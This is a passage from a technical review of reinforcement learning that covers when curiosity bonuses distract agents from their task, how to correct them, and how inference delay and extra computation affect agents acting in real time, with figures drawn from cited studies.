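*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, October 2026) gives a more general analysis of what an agent with no task reward would do if it found the policy that earns the most bonus.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display switched off. The display responds to button presses with random digits and colours, but the agent already knows the odds of each, so it has nothing to learn from the display. It can hear the alarm in both cases.

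| The bonus pays for | The agent's choice |
|---|---|
| Rarely seen observations (a pseudo-count) | Play, if it collects the bonus for at least 64 steps |
| Surprising observations | Play |
| Influence over what it observes next | Play |
| Information about the alarm | Inspect, if it discounts later bonuses |

The display is another noisy TV, but the agent can partly control it, so a bonus for influence also draws the agent to it. Only the last bonus rewards the agent for learning about the world.

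Even that bonus favours inspection only if later rewards are discounted. Viteri and colleagues assume a 50 per cent chance that the alarm never rings, and otherwise a delay whose probability halves with each extra tick. The agent therefore starts with exactly two bits of uncertainty. Inspecting provides some of this information immediately. An agent that plays gets it gradually, since the alarm either rings or becomes less and less likely to. Without discounting, both choices earn two bits in the end, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. But an agent that skipped the inspection can't be sure, after any finite wait, that the alarm won't ring.

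How the bonus measures learning also matters. In another example, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or three of them one after another and never the fourth. A bonus for information gives four bits for the first option and three for the second. A bonus for the total change in the agent's probabilities gives 1.875 for the first option and 1 for each step of the second, or 3 in total, so the agent gets a larger bonus for learning fewer bits.

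LPM belongs with the bonuses that reward information, since Hou and colleagues designed it to follow information gain. ICM's prediction error resembles the bonus for surprise, although Viteri and colleagues did not analyse ICM, RND or LPM. Their results concern the best possible policy for each bonus, which an agent in training may never find. The agent may still learn useful things while searching for it.

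### When exploring pays more than finishing

A bonus can also distract an agent in an environment without noise. *Intrinsic Rewards from Self-Organizing Feature Maps for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an experiment with a small game called Ordeal. The player earns one point for finding a sword in a cave and another for using it to kill a dangerous duck in a second cave, which ends the game. An agent with an RND bonus learned to fetch the sword but never went on to the duck.

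The bonus averaged about 0.005 per step, and an episode could last 500 steps:

500 × 0.005 = 2.5

The agent could earn at most 2 points from the task. Killing the duck would have ended the episode and the bonuses, so the agent kept exploring until time ran out. If this explanation is right, it is reward hacking in the same sense as watching the screen, because the agent gave up task reward for a higher total.

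The researchers offer this explanation only as a hypothesis and say they did little tuning. The sum also leaves out discounting. At γ = 0.99, 500 steps at 0.005 would be worth only about 0.5 at the start of the episode, so a player who killed the duck quickly would do better. An agent with an ICM bonus solved the game in every run, which suggests that the problem was the size of the bonus rather than the use of one.

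The corridor shows how the outcome depends on β. Suppose the robot has visited every cell equally often, so each move earns the same bonus, b (including the factor β). If b stayed constant, moving about forever would return 100b, while walking to the goal would return 9.14 + 9.56b. Staying in the corridor therefore returns more if b is above 0.101. With the count bonus and β = 1, b stays above this threshold until the robot has visited each cell about 98 times. With β = 0.1, b never reaches it, because even a first visit earns only 0.1.

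Finding a safe β this way requires knowing the best return in advance. Several researchers have instead tried to change the bonus so that it can't alter the best policy. One method gives the bonus as usual and subtracts it at the end of the episode, so that the total bonus is the same whatever the agent does, much as in potential-based shaping. But discounting makes the final subtraction very large in a long game. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a subtraction of about 23,000 on the last.

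Forbes and colleagues tested this method on Montezuma's Revenge with an RND bonus, and the agent never scored a point. Taking each bonus back one step later worked better but was still significantly worse than ordinary RND. They also tried reducing β steadily to zero by the halfway point of training. The agent did well at first, then lost much of its score as the bonus disappeared.

Their own method, ADOPS, leaves the bonus alone unless it would change which actions look good. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus. Before paying a bonus, it checks whether the action is worse for the task than its current policy:

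- If the action is worse for the task but the bonus would make it look at least as good overall, the agent reduces the bonus until the action looks slightly worse.
- If the action is at least as good for the task but would look worse overall, the agent raises the bonus until it no longer does.

Suppose a robot already knows the way to the goal and is standing in front of the screen. Staying for one more tick lowers its task return from 9.14 to 9.04. If the screen gives a bonus of 0.5, ADOPS cuts it to just under 0.09, slightly less than the return lost by staying. ADOPS would leave a bonus of 0.05 unchanged, because it is too small to make staying the better choice.

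After this correction, an action looks worse than the current policy on combined task reward and bonus exactly when it is worse for the task. Forbes and colleagues use this to prove that ADOPS preserves the best policies. The proof assumes that value estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm never settles on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve. Before the agent finds any task reward, every action looks equally good for the task, so ADOPS does not reduce any bonus and the agent can still explore freely.

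Because value estimates are poor early in training, the researchers also tried phasing in the correction gradually. This version scored higher than ordinary RND (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each), and every version of ADOPS did better than the earlier methods. These results are encouraging but modest, and they come from a single game.

### A detour during training

A curiosity bonus can temporarily worsen an agent's performance but improve it in the end. Martinez-Baselga, Riazuelo and Montano (2023), in *Improving robot navigation in crowded environments using intrinsic rewards*, trained a simulated robot to cross a space where ten people were walking. The people avoided one another but could not see the robot. The researchers replayed one fixed scene at several stages of training, with no random moves, and measured how long the robot took to reach its goal.

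| Training episodes | Time with ICM bonus |
|---|---|
| 500 | 15.5 seconds |
| 2,500 | 11.8 seconds |
| 5,000 | 25 seconds |
| Final policy | 9.2 seconds |

After 2,500 episodes the robot had found a good route, but after 5,000 it took more than twice as long. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues explain that it had started seeking out uncertain situations near people and the goal, where the bonus was high. They regard this as effective exploration because the robot's final policy was faster than one trained with ε-greedy exploration, which took 11.0 seconds in the same scene.

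Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on when training stops. After 5,000 episodes, the robot was giving up speed, which its designers wanted, for a bonus they did not value in itself. A robot released at that point would have been a reward hacker, but by the end of training the bonus had worked as intended.

One scene is weak evidence of how much the bonus helps. Over 1,000 random scenes of the same type, the bonus raised the success rate from 94.0 to 96.8 per cent, but the average journey took about as long (11.4 seconds, compared with 11.3 without it).

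The robot used the same β throughout training. A β that fell once the robot had found a good route might have shortened the detour. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, go further and let β depend on the state:

total reward = task reward + α × β(s) × bonus

Here α is a small constant, and a network outputs β(s) between 0.1 and 2. The network learns to make the weighted bonus rise and fall with the task reward that follows. For example, β rises in a room where exploring often leads to success and falls in one where it leads only to more novelty.

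Nguyen and Nguyen tested this with ICM on five grid tasks. On four of them, agents learned more steadily than with a fixed β and did not need a new setting for each task. In two tasks with doors, β fell close to its minimum by the end of training, so the agents explored less once they knew what to do. They did not test the method on moving crowds, and it does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same when the bonus is added.

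The method had no clear advantage in the fifth task, a large empty room with a reward only at the goal. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every return is zero and the network has nothing to compare the bonus with, so β stays near its starting value. The method therefore helps least when the task reward is extremely rare, which is also when the agent depends most on its bonus.

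## What does computation cost when the environment does not wait?

Suppose a robot has a tick of 20 milliseconds and needs 100 milliseconds to choose an action. Five ticks pass before the action is ready, and during that time the motors might stop or repeat the last command. When the action takes effect, it responds to a situation that is five ticks old.

The usual turn-based model, a Markov decision process, leaves out the time an agent takes to decide, so one that takes a minute per decision looks as good as one that makes the same decisions in a millisecond each.

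### Acting before learning

An agent can recover some of the lost time by changing the order of its steps. Many algorithms observe the new state, choose an action, update their values from the previous step, and only then carry out the action. *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues, 2018) moves the action ahead of the update. In an environment that waits for the agent, the agent learns the same policy with either order.

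Researchers tested the reordered agent on a robot arm that swung down towards an egg. The agent had learned to stop the arm when a person pressed a button. The researchers added 50 milliseconds to each learning update to imitate a larger system. In 80 attempts with each algorithm, the conventional agent failed to stop in time more than four times as often as the reordered one. The reordered agent did about as well as a hard-wired stop.

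The reordered agent still can't respond to anything that happens during an update. In another experiment, its typical reaction time was about half the added delay, because the signal arrived on average halfway through an update. Learning in parallel with acting avoids this wait, but choosing an action still takes time.

### Adding the pending action to the state

In Ramstedt and Pal's one-tick model, the observed state is not enough to decide on. A corridor robot that sees cell 3 will be in cell 4 when its new decision takes effect if its pending move is "right", but in cell 2 if it is "left". The researchers therefore add the pending action, *a*, to the state:

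x = (s, a)

While the environment carries out *a*, the agent chooses the next action, *a*′, so the next state is (*s*′, *a*′). With this larger state, the real-time problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard algorithms can solve.

Agents whose actions take effect one tick late may learn more slowly. A new choice changes only which action is pending, not the next reward or the robot's next position, so the agent needs two updates instead of one to learn an action's effect. When Ramstedt and Pal ran Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used off-policy algorithm, with this delay in simulated robot tasks, its returns fell. Their own algorithm, Real-Time Actor-Critic, has the delay built into its update and doesn't have to learn about it from data. It learned much faster than SAC under the delay. In four of six tasks, it also beat SAC running without the delay, though Ramstedt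 and Pal think this was partly because it used one network for two jobs that SAC gives to separate networks.

The number of states grows exponentially with the delay. With a delay of five ticks, the corridor robot would have five pending moves, and each cell would become 2⁵ = 32 states.

### Three sources of lost reward

Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, work out how much a slow agent loses. They measure its regret, the reward it misses compared with an ideal policy that acts on every tick without delay, and split it into three parts:

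regret = learning + inaction + delay

Let T be the elapsed time, m the length of a tick, i the average time between the agent's actions and c the inference delay. T/i is then the number of actions the agent has taken. In the worst case, the three parts grow as follows:

- **Learning:** at least in proportion to √(T/i). This is the cost of exploring and making mistakes, which an agent also pays in an environment that pauses.
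- **Inaction:** in proportion to (T/i) × (i − m)/m. This counts the ticks on which the agent has no action ready and the environment applies a default, such as standing still.
- **Delay:** at least in proportion to (T/i) × (1 − p^⌈c/m⌉). This is the cost of acting on old observations. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to whole ticks, and p is the probability of the likeliest next state, taken where the environment is hardest to predict.

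With a 20-millisecond tick and 100 milliseconds of inference, an agent that makes one decision at a time acts 10 times per second. Its inaction term is 10 × (100 − 20)/20 = 40 per second, meaning that the default action is used in 40 of the 50 ticks each second. More training does not reduce this term, which stays the same for as long as the agent runs. The learning term grows only with the square root of time, so its average per second shrinks towards zero.

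Riemer and colleagues remove the inaction by running several copies of the policy at once. Five copies start 20 milliseconds apart, and each takes 100 milliseconds, so one finishes on every tick. The copies must be staggered because if all five started together, they would finish together, and four of the five actions would be wasted.

| | One process | Five staggered processes |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per second | 10 | 50 |
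| Ticks per second left to the default action | 40 | 0 |
| Age of the observation behind each action | 5 ticks | 5 ticks |
| Delay term per decision, if p = 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Processors needed | 1 | 5 |

The delay term is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23 in both columns, because extra processes do not make any single decision faster. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 on each tick when its action suits the current state and 0 otherwise, and the state stays the same each tick with probability 0.95. One process earns about 8 of a possible 50 per second, and five processes earn about 39. With five processes, the agent loses the other 11 because the state sometimes changes while it is computing.

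The delay an agent can tolerate therefore depends on how predictable the environment is. With p = 0.99, the agent loses only about 0.05 per decision from the same five ticks. In a fully deterministic environment it loses nothing, because it can in principle learn what the state will be when its action arrives. A tighter version of the bound counts only changes that affect the best action. The random screen beside the corridor makes every image unpredictable, but the robot's best action is still to walk to the goal, so the screen adds no loss by this measure.

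Ramstedt and Pal's remedy of adding pending actions to the state does not work with staggered copies, because when one copy starts, the others are still computing the actions that will come before its own. If inference time varies, one scheduling method makes every copy wait as long as the slowest decision so far, which keeps the actions evenly spaced. Another uses the average time, which requires fewer processors but spaces the actions unevenly and makes the problem harder to learn.

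### Large networks on a Game Boy

Riemer and colleagues tested staggering on Game Boy games running at their normal speed of about 60 frames per second, with "press nothing" as the default action. Their agents learned with DQN, and acting and learning ran in separate processes so that neither delayed the game.

In Pokémon Blue, the agent had to win a series of battles or catch a series of wild Pokémon. The game waits for the player, so a slow agent only loses time. With a network of 100 million parameters, an agent that made one decision at a time could act only once every 70 frames, which is more than a second. The staggered agent progressed considerably faster because it pressed more buttons; progress per button press was about the same. Differences were smaller with networks of 1 million and 10 million parameters, which could act every 5 and 8 frames without staggering. The game can take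 up to 17 frames to respond, so faster decisions help these smaller networks little.

Delay does more harm in Tetris because the pieces keep falling. Agents that computed one decision at a time did no better than random play when their networks had a million parameters or more. Staggered agents scored much higher, even with the inference delay of a network with a billion parameters. That delay was nearly 600 frames, or about ten seconds, so acting on every frame would take nearly 600 processes.

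The Tetris result shows that an agent can tolerate such a delay, but not that a larger network plays better. The researchers isolated the effect of timing by training a small network with the delays they had measured for the large ones. Training the large networks gave the same general trend. The agents played far below human level in both games, and Riemer and colleagues doubt that more skilful play would be possible with such long delays.

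In Atari games, the effect of delay depended on how predictable the game was. Staggered agents beat human scores in Krull, which is fairly predictable, despite significant delay. In Boxing, the opponent moves so randomly that even a delay of three frames, or a twentieth of a second, made human-level play very difficult.

### Learning how long to think

Some decisions need more thought than others, but a fixed inference delay gives them all the same amount of time. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its own delay.

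The agent has three parts. A planner simulates possible futures before choosing an action, and its choices improve with more simulations. A reflex policy uses the planner's neural network without the simulations and produces an action in about two milliseconds. A small network, the gating policy, sets the number of ticks, k, to spend on planning. If k = 1, the agent acts on that tick. If k = 4, the agent follows the reflex policy for the first three ticks while the planner runs, then takes the planner's action on the fourth.

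The gating policy learns by reinforcement learning, with the planner held fixed. Its estimate of the return after choosing k is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k V(s_k)

where V(s_k) is the estimated value of the state in which the agent can next choose how long to plan. The formula has no separate penalty for thinking. If the agent plans for too long and a ghost catches Pac-Man, the lost points appear in the rewards. The designer therefore doesn't have to put a price on computation, which would be one more proxy that could be wrong.

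Deciding how long to plan also takes time, but one pass through the gating network takes far less than a search. In the three games below, the planner ran 32 simulations per tick whatever the value of k, so the gating policy had no more computation per tick than the methods it was compared with. It controlled only how the simulations were grouped. The scores are averages over 100 games.

| Game | Best fixed planning time | Gating policy | Gain |
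|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 | 10.3% |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 | 65% |
| Snake | 14.91 | 16.54 | 10.9% |

The gain in Tetris is much more reliable than those in Pac-Man and Snake. In a separate set of runs, the same kind of agent scored 44.0 in Tetris but only 2,246 in Pac-Man and 15.18 in Snake, which would reduce the gains in Pac-Man and Snake to about 4 and 2 per cent respectively.

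The gating policy was also tested on speed versions of the board games Hex and Go, where the position stays the same while a player thinks, but the player's clock runs down. In matches against other strategies, it had an average expected score of 0.58 in Hex and 0.59 in Go. The best fixed planning times scored 0.43 and 0.51.

The gating policy learned to plan in different situations in each game. In Pac-Man, it reacted immediately when a ghost was near and planned longest when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it reacted quickly on an almost empty board and planned more on a crowded one, where a badly placed piece does more damage. A rule of always planning longer in danger would therefore have failed in Pac-Man, because a nearby ghost leaves no time to plan.

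All these results came from simulations that assumed each search would finish on time. To test that assumption, Muppidi and colleagues ran the game on one graphics processor and the planner on another, without retraining. They tried three types of processor and speeds of 8 to 12 frames per second. At 9 frames per second, scores stayed close to those in simulation. Problems appeared at higher speeds and on slower hardware. On the slowest processor, the Tetris planner missed 0.05 per cent of its deadlines at 8 frames per second and 51 per cent at 12. These speeds are well below the 60 frames per second of the Game Boy experiments.

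The method also relies on a perfect simulator. The planner has to predict the state of the game when its action arrives, so it simulates the reflex actions the agent will take in the meantime and searches from the resulting state. For these games, the planner can use the game's own code as the simulator. A robot in a crowded corridor has no exact simulator of the people around it, and the researchers leave planning with a learned, imperfect model to future work.

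### Robot policies that act while they wait

The problem is acute in robotics because many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists estimated delays for one such model, π0, on a robot with a 20-millisecond tick.

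| Where the model runs | Delay | Full ticks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre processor, directly connected | 3.2 ms | 0 |
| Consumer graphics card | 31.1 ms | 1 |
| Computer on board the robot | 52.6 ms | 2 |
| Nearby server over 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 |
| Distant cloud server over 4G | 273.4 ms | 13 |

Delays can be longer in practice. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay for π0 on a standard consumer graphics card at about 100 milliseconds, or five ticks, as in the example above.

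These models usually produce a sequence of actions, called a chunk. The robot can carry out one chunk while the model computes the next, so a single process can keep it moving. But chunking does not make the observations newer, and the robot may jerk when it switches chunks. Chunking can also make learning from scratch much harder because, as Riemer and colleagues point out, the number of possible chunks grows exponentially with their length. With six buttons, there are 7,776 sequences of five presses.

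Agouzoul compared four ways to reduce the harm from delay in trained policies. On simulated robot-arm tasks, simply switching to each new chunk of actions succeeded about 61 per cent of the time without delay and 10 to 12 per cent with a delay of 20 ticks. For most delays, the best method was to add a small network that corrected every action using the latest observation. Its success rate fell only from about 70 to 58 per cent, but it needed three quarters more computation per chunk.

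**Learning under delay.** Zhu and colleagues asked whether a robot can also improve by reinforcement learning while it runs this way. Their large model turns random noise into movements. They kept it fixed and trained a small network to steer it by choosing the noise. If the small network receives only the observation from the start of the inference, the problem that Ramstedt and Pal described arises, because the robot will carry out several more actions before the new ones take effect. But those actions are already known when they are part of a chunk, so Zhu and colleagues could add them to the small network's input.

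The small network also received a newer observation than the large model. The large model processes images and language first and doesn't need the noise from the small network until later, so the small network can wait before it runs. On the real robot, the full delay was 10 ticks at 60 ticks per second. The small network could run 3 ticks after the start, so its observation was 50 milliseconds newer.

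The robot had to plug in a power connector, put a shoe into a narrow bag and stand up a bag that was lying down. It began with a success rate of about 40 per cent and came close to 100 per cent on all three tasks after 100 to 125 attempts. Without the extra inputs, the same learning method struggled to reach 80 per cent on two of the tasks in that time and took nearly twice as long on the third. The known actions alone were enough for the connector and the shoe, but standing up the bag also required the newer observation.

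In simulation, Zhu and colleagues also tried a small network that corrected every action using the current state, and it did worse than steering. This appears to conflict with Agouzoul's results, but Agouzoul trained the correction network in advance, while Zhu and colleagues' network had to learn by trial and error. Using the current state may therefore not make up for a correction that is hard to learn.

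**Learning only from executed actions.** Gao, Nong and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothRL*, deal with another consequence of chunks, which is that the robot never carries out most of the actions the model produces. Their model plans 32 actions at a time, at 30 ticks per second, and a new chunk takes over every 200 milliseconds, or 6 ticks:

- The first 6 actions are out of date when the chunk is ready, because the previous chunk has already covered those ticks.
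- The robot carries out the next 6.
- The next chunk replaces the remaining 20.

Gao and colleagues apply the learning signal only to the 6 actions that the robot carried out, whereas a standard update would also adjust the policy for actions that had no effect on the result. The agent's value estimate still accounts for the previous chunk's 6 actions, since they determine where the robot will be when the agent's new actions begin.

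The delay must be the same every time, so the system waits if the model finishes early. Like the evenly spaced version of staggering, this gives up some speed for regular timing. If inference takes longer than 200 milliseconds, the system can't keep to the schedule.

| Task | Before learning | After 250 attempts | Test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing an object into a bin | 39% | 94% | 18 |
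| Putting the cap on a pen | 8% | 83% | 12 |
| Cutting open a taped box | 30% | 90% | 10 |

The robot cannot pause to compute during a toss. Stopping between chunks would bring the arm almost to rest in mid-swing, leaving it too little time to regain speed before release. The gains are large, but there were so few test attempts that one more failure on the box would have lowered the result from 90 to 80 per cent. People also corrected the robot during training, and the study did not compare its method with another form of reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the method's handling of delay.

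### Control in microseconds

At the other extreme, a controller may have only a few microseconds to act. In *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware*, Scomparin, Caselle and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to steady an electron beam in a ring 110 metres around. The beam swings from side to side about 700,000 times per second, and the agent pushes it with an electric signal. The loop from measurement to action takes 2.8 microseconds, about 1/7,000 of a 20-millisecond tick.

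An ordinary processor is too slow for this, and its timing varies too much. The researchers therefore put the policy on specialised hardware and kept it tiny, with eight inputs (the latest eight measurements of the beam's position) and 16 hidden units. Even so, the beam completes about two swings before the agent's action reaches it. Riemer and colleagues' analysis allows a long delay when the environment is easy to predict, as it is here because the beam moves so regularly.

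Learning takes place on a separate computer in the control room. The hardware records 2,048 steps, too few for a bad policy to lose the beam, and sends them to that computer, which updates the policy with PPO and loads the new version onto the hardware. PPO needs a lot of data, but the accelerator produces experience so quickly that the agent can train on the real machine without a simulator. The trained agent performed about as well as the accelerator's commercial feedback system.

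The control-room computer also calculates the rewards from the recorded measurements and actions. The agent needs the rewards only for training, so even a complicated reward would add nothing to the 2.8 microseconds.

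## How much computation do curiosity bonuses add, and does it slow the agent's reactions?

As with the accelerator's rewards, an agent normally needs its curiosity bonus only for training. It chooses an action by passing its observation through its policy, without computing the bonus. After training, the designer can delete the bonus and its networks, and the agent will react as fast as one that never had them.

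During training, the bonus can be calculated well after the agent acts. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library of eight curiosity bonuses that does this. After the agent collects a batch of experience, the library calculates all the bonuses for that batch at once, then trains the networks behind them. Some bonuses, such as E3B, which keeps a running summary of the episode, need a little work at every step, but the next action doesn't have to wait for that work.

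### When a bonus delays the next action

The most common cause of delay is a program that runs every step in sequence. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) describes one such agent. It chooses an action, carries it out, calculates the bonus, updates its Q-network, updates the network that produces the bonus, and only then chooses again. On a robot, computing the bonus and updating its network would therefore delay the next action.

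A policy that takes the bonus as an input also has to wait for the bonus to be computed. A designer might do this so that the agent can behave differently in unfamiliar places. Giving the policy the bonus from the previous tick would avoid the delay.

Curiosity bonuses can take much more computation if the agent plans its moves to gain information, because it then has to estimate bonuses for moves it has not made. Comparing 20 routes of five moves each takes 100 estimates. At 1 millisecond per estimate, the corridor robot would need 100 milliseconds, or two ticks, before it could move, unless it can calculate many estimates at once.

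### A budget for one tick

Suppose the corridor robot's policy takes 5 milliseconds, a learning update takes 30, and calculating the bonus and training its network take another 20. A single processor does these jobs one after another. Without the bonus they take 35 milliseconds, which leaves 15 to spare in each 50-millisecond tick. With the bonus they take 55, so the next sensor reading arrives 5 milliseconds before the processor is free.

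If the program then waits for the next reading, the robot gets a new action only every second tick. If it instead uses the reading it just missed, the delay grows by 5 milliseconds with each decision, and after ten decisions the program is a whole tick behind.

Giving priority to acting solves this. The processor interrupts its other work whenever a reading arrives and spends 5 milliseconds on the action. That leaves 45 milliseconds per tick for work that takes 50, so the actions are on time but the learner falls behind. A second processor would give the learner the full 50 milliseconds, but that leaves no time for copying data or for slow updates.

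| Arrangement | New actions per 100 ticks | Learning updates per 100 ticks |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus, everything in sequence | 100 | 100 |
| Bonus, in sequence, waiting for a new reading | 50 | 50 |
| Bonus, in sequence, using the missed reading | 91 | 91 |
| Bonus, with priority for acting | 100 | 90 |
| Bonus, with learning on a second processor | 100 | 100 at most |

If the learner falls behind, the agent learns somewhat more slowly. An off-policy agent can store its records and make fewer updates per step. An on-policy agent has to discard some of its data or learn from actions that a slightly older policy chose. But if someone steps into the corridor, the robot still has an action ready 5 milliseconds after its next sensor reading.

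### When does a bonus save time?

Let N₀ be the number of steps the agent needs to learn the task without a bonus, and t₀ the average time per step. N₁ and t₁ are the same quantities with the bonus. The bonus saves wall-clock time if N₁t₁ is less than N₀t₀, which is the same as

N₀ / N₁ > t₁ / t₀

The bonus therefore has to cut the number of steps by a larger factor than it lengthens each step.

If a simulator waits for the agent, all the extra computation is added to t₁. When a simulated move takes 1 millisecond, the bonus lengthens each step from 36 to 56 milliseconds, a factor of 1.56. The bonus then saves time only if the agent learns in less than 64 per cent of the original steps. On a real robot, a step takes 50 milliseconds even if the computer finishes early, so any computation that fits within the step adds no time.

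Suppose the bonus reduces the steps needed from 100,000 to 70,000:

| Where the agent trains | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 60 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Robot, with learning on a second processor | 83 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Robot, in sequence, waiting for a new reading | 83 minutes | 117 minutes |

The same bonus slows training in the simulator but speeds it up on the robot, as long as learning does not delay the robot's actions. The robot's designer still pays for the second processor and its electricity.

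The number of steps a bonus saves often matters more than the computation it adds to each step. In the 30-cell corridor with resets, a random search takes 3.4 years on average, so a bonus that guided the robot to the goal would justify almost any amount of computation. A bonus that doesn't reduce the number of steps at all wastes time in a simulator, even if it needs little computation. This was the case in most of the Atari games that Ali Taïga and colleagues tested.

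### Early measurements

Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, timed two bonuses on a laptop with a four-core Intel i7 processor. The first, surprisal, is larger the less probable the agent's model thought the outcome was:

bonus = −log P(s′ | s, a)

The second was VIME, a 2016 method that rewards the agent for gaining information about how its environment works. The task was to make a simulated two-legged robot run, with no reward until it had covered a certain distance. The times are averages over five runs.

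| | No bonus | Surprisal | VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 13 s | 30 s | 3 min 52 s |
| Time to finish 15 rounds of training | 1 min 51 s | 3 min 23 s | 6 min 21 s |

Surprisal added 92 seconds and VIME added 270, so Achiam and Sastry concluded that their surprisal bonus needed about a third as much extra computation. But they do not say whether the times for 15 rounds include start-up. If start-up is included, VIME spent only 2 minutes 29 seconds on training, compared with 2 minutes 53 seconds for surprisal, and surprisal no longer has an advantage.

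There is still a good reason to expect VIME to be slower over a long run. Surprisal needs only a forward pass through the model, which computes a prediction, and a computer can make many such passes at once. VIME also needs a backward pass, which works out how the model's weights should change. The software of the time could not efficiently do this for many separate steps together. For N steps on n processor threads, the times to calculate the bonuses are

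surprisal: N × t_f / (k × n)

VIME: N × (t_f + t_b) / n

where t_f and t_b are the times for a forward and a backward pass, and k is the number of forward passes that can run together. If the two kinds of pass take equally long, VIME's bonuses take 2k times as long to calculate. Both methods also have to train their models, which took about the same time in this test, so the difference in total cost is smaller.

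Achiam and Sastry used 5,000 steps per round in their main experiments on this task. If their speed test did the same, surprisal added about 1.2 milliseconds per step and VIME added about 3.6. Either would fit easily into a 50-millisecond tick, but the networks were small and took 20 numbers as input, not camera images.

Training took 1.8 times as long with the surprisal bonus as with no bonus. The extra time was worthwhile because the typical agent without a bonus never earned any reward on this task.

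A bonus can also need a lot of memory. To estimate visit counts, Lobel and colleagues' agent labels each visit to a state with 20 random values of +1 or −1 and trains a network to predict them. The best prediction of each value is its average over the visits so far. After n visits, the square of that average is about 1/n, so the agent can estimate the count from the network's output.

The researchers found that running times were roughly similar for all the bonuses they compared, on machines with four processors and one Nvidia 3090 Ti graphics card. They do not give a running time without a bonus, so readers can infer little about how much time a bonus adds. They reserved 16 gigabytes of memory for most experiments, but 160 gigabytes for the coin-flip method on Montezuma's Revenge.

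The difference came from the number of stored states. If the agent deletes its records of a familiar state, that state can later look new, so the researchers kept 20 million states instead of the usual one million. At one byte per pixel, 20 million of the game's 84-by-84 images take about 141 gigabytes. Storing 5 million, or about 35 gigabytes, still gave good results.

### Recent measurements

Newer studies show that extra models slow training, but few give exact times. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) timed agents on Craftax, a large survival game in which the player has to plan far ahead. PPO took longer with an RND bonus than without one. They published the times only as a chart and did not name the hardware, so the slowdown is hard to compare with other results.

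They also measured what the agents scored in a billion steps, which the table shows as a percentage of the maximum. An entropy bonus is a small reward for choosing actions more randomly, and it needs no extra network.

| Agent | Without entropy bonus | With entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.31% | 11.66% |
| PPO with RND | 9.62% | 11.68% |

RND made almost no difference in either column, and the gaps are much smaller than the variation between runs. By the break-even rule, its extra computation was wasted here. The entropy bonus needs much less computation and raised the score by about a quarter.

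Combining bonuses adds computation. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model*, tried combinations of up to four on a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. The number of frames the agent could train on per second fell significantly as they added bonuses. Combinations of three tended to work best in small grid worlds. Pairs tended to work best in a more varied set of games, where a third and fourth bonus slowed training without improving the result. The researchers recommend using no more than three.

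The overhead is not always large. The method in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) trains two extra value networks for each of its intrinsic rewards. On a simulated maze and a robot-arm task, its average running time over ten runs was still close to PPO's on a desktop with an RTX 4070 Super. But the researchers reused one set of intrinsic rewards to save computation, and an agent that had to learn its own would need more.

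Hou and colleagues compare the computation needed by LPM, the noise-resistant bonus described earlier, with that of other methods by counting networks, and they give no timings. They estimate that LPM's two networks need about as much computation as a rival method's single network with two outputs, and much less than methods with several prediction models. On Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps and RND after about 50 million, so LPM would start scoring sooner if each of its steps took less than 2.5 times as long as RND's.

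All these timings come from games and simulated robots, so they don't measure how a bonus affects a physical robot's reactions or how many updates the robot's computer completes while it is moving. A direct test would run the same policy on the same robot with the bonus on and off, and count late actions and missed updates.

### Cheaper bonuses

The simplest way to reduce the added computation is to train the bonus network less often. In *RLeXplore*, Yuan and colleagues compared training it as often as the policy with training it 50, 10 or 1 per cent of the time. They ran each setting ten times on Super Mario Bros. and a grid world with a locked door. Most bonuses worked well across the whole range, and no setting was best overall, so a designer can reasonably start by training the network infrequently.

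Training the bonus's network less often reduces the average computation time but not necessarily the longest delay. Suppose that calculating the bonus takes 5 of the robot's 20 milliseconds and training the network takes the other 15. If the network trains on every tenth tick, the average computation time per tick falls from 55 to 41.5 milliseconds, which fits into the tick. But the computation still takes 55 milliseconds on every tenth tick, so the next action is late. To avoid this, the program has to spread the training over several ticks or run it in the background.

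Storing each bonus with its record also saves computation. Lobel and colleagues' agent calculates the bonus once, when it visits a state, and uses the stored value whenever it replays that record. With 32 records in each update, recalculating the bonuses would take 32 calculations. But stored bonuses go out of date. The record of a first visit keeps its bonus of 1 even when a new visit to the same state would earn only 0.1.

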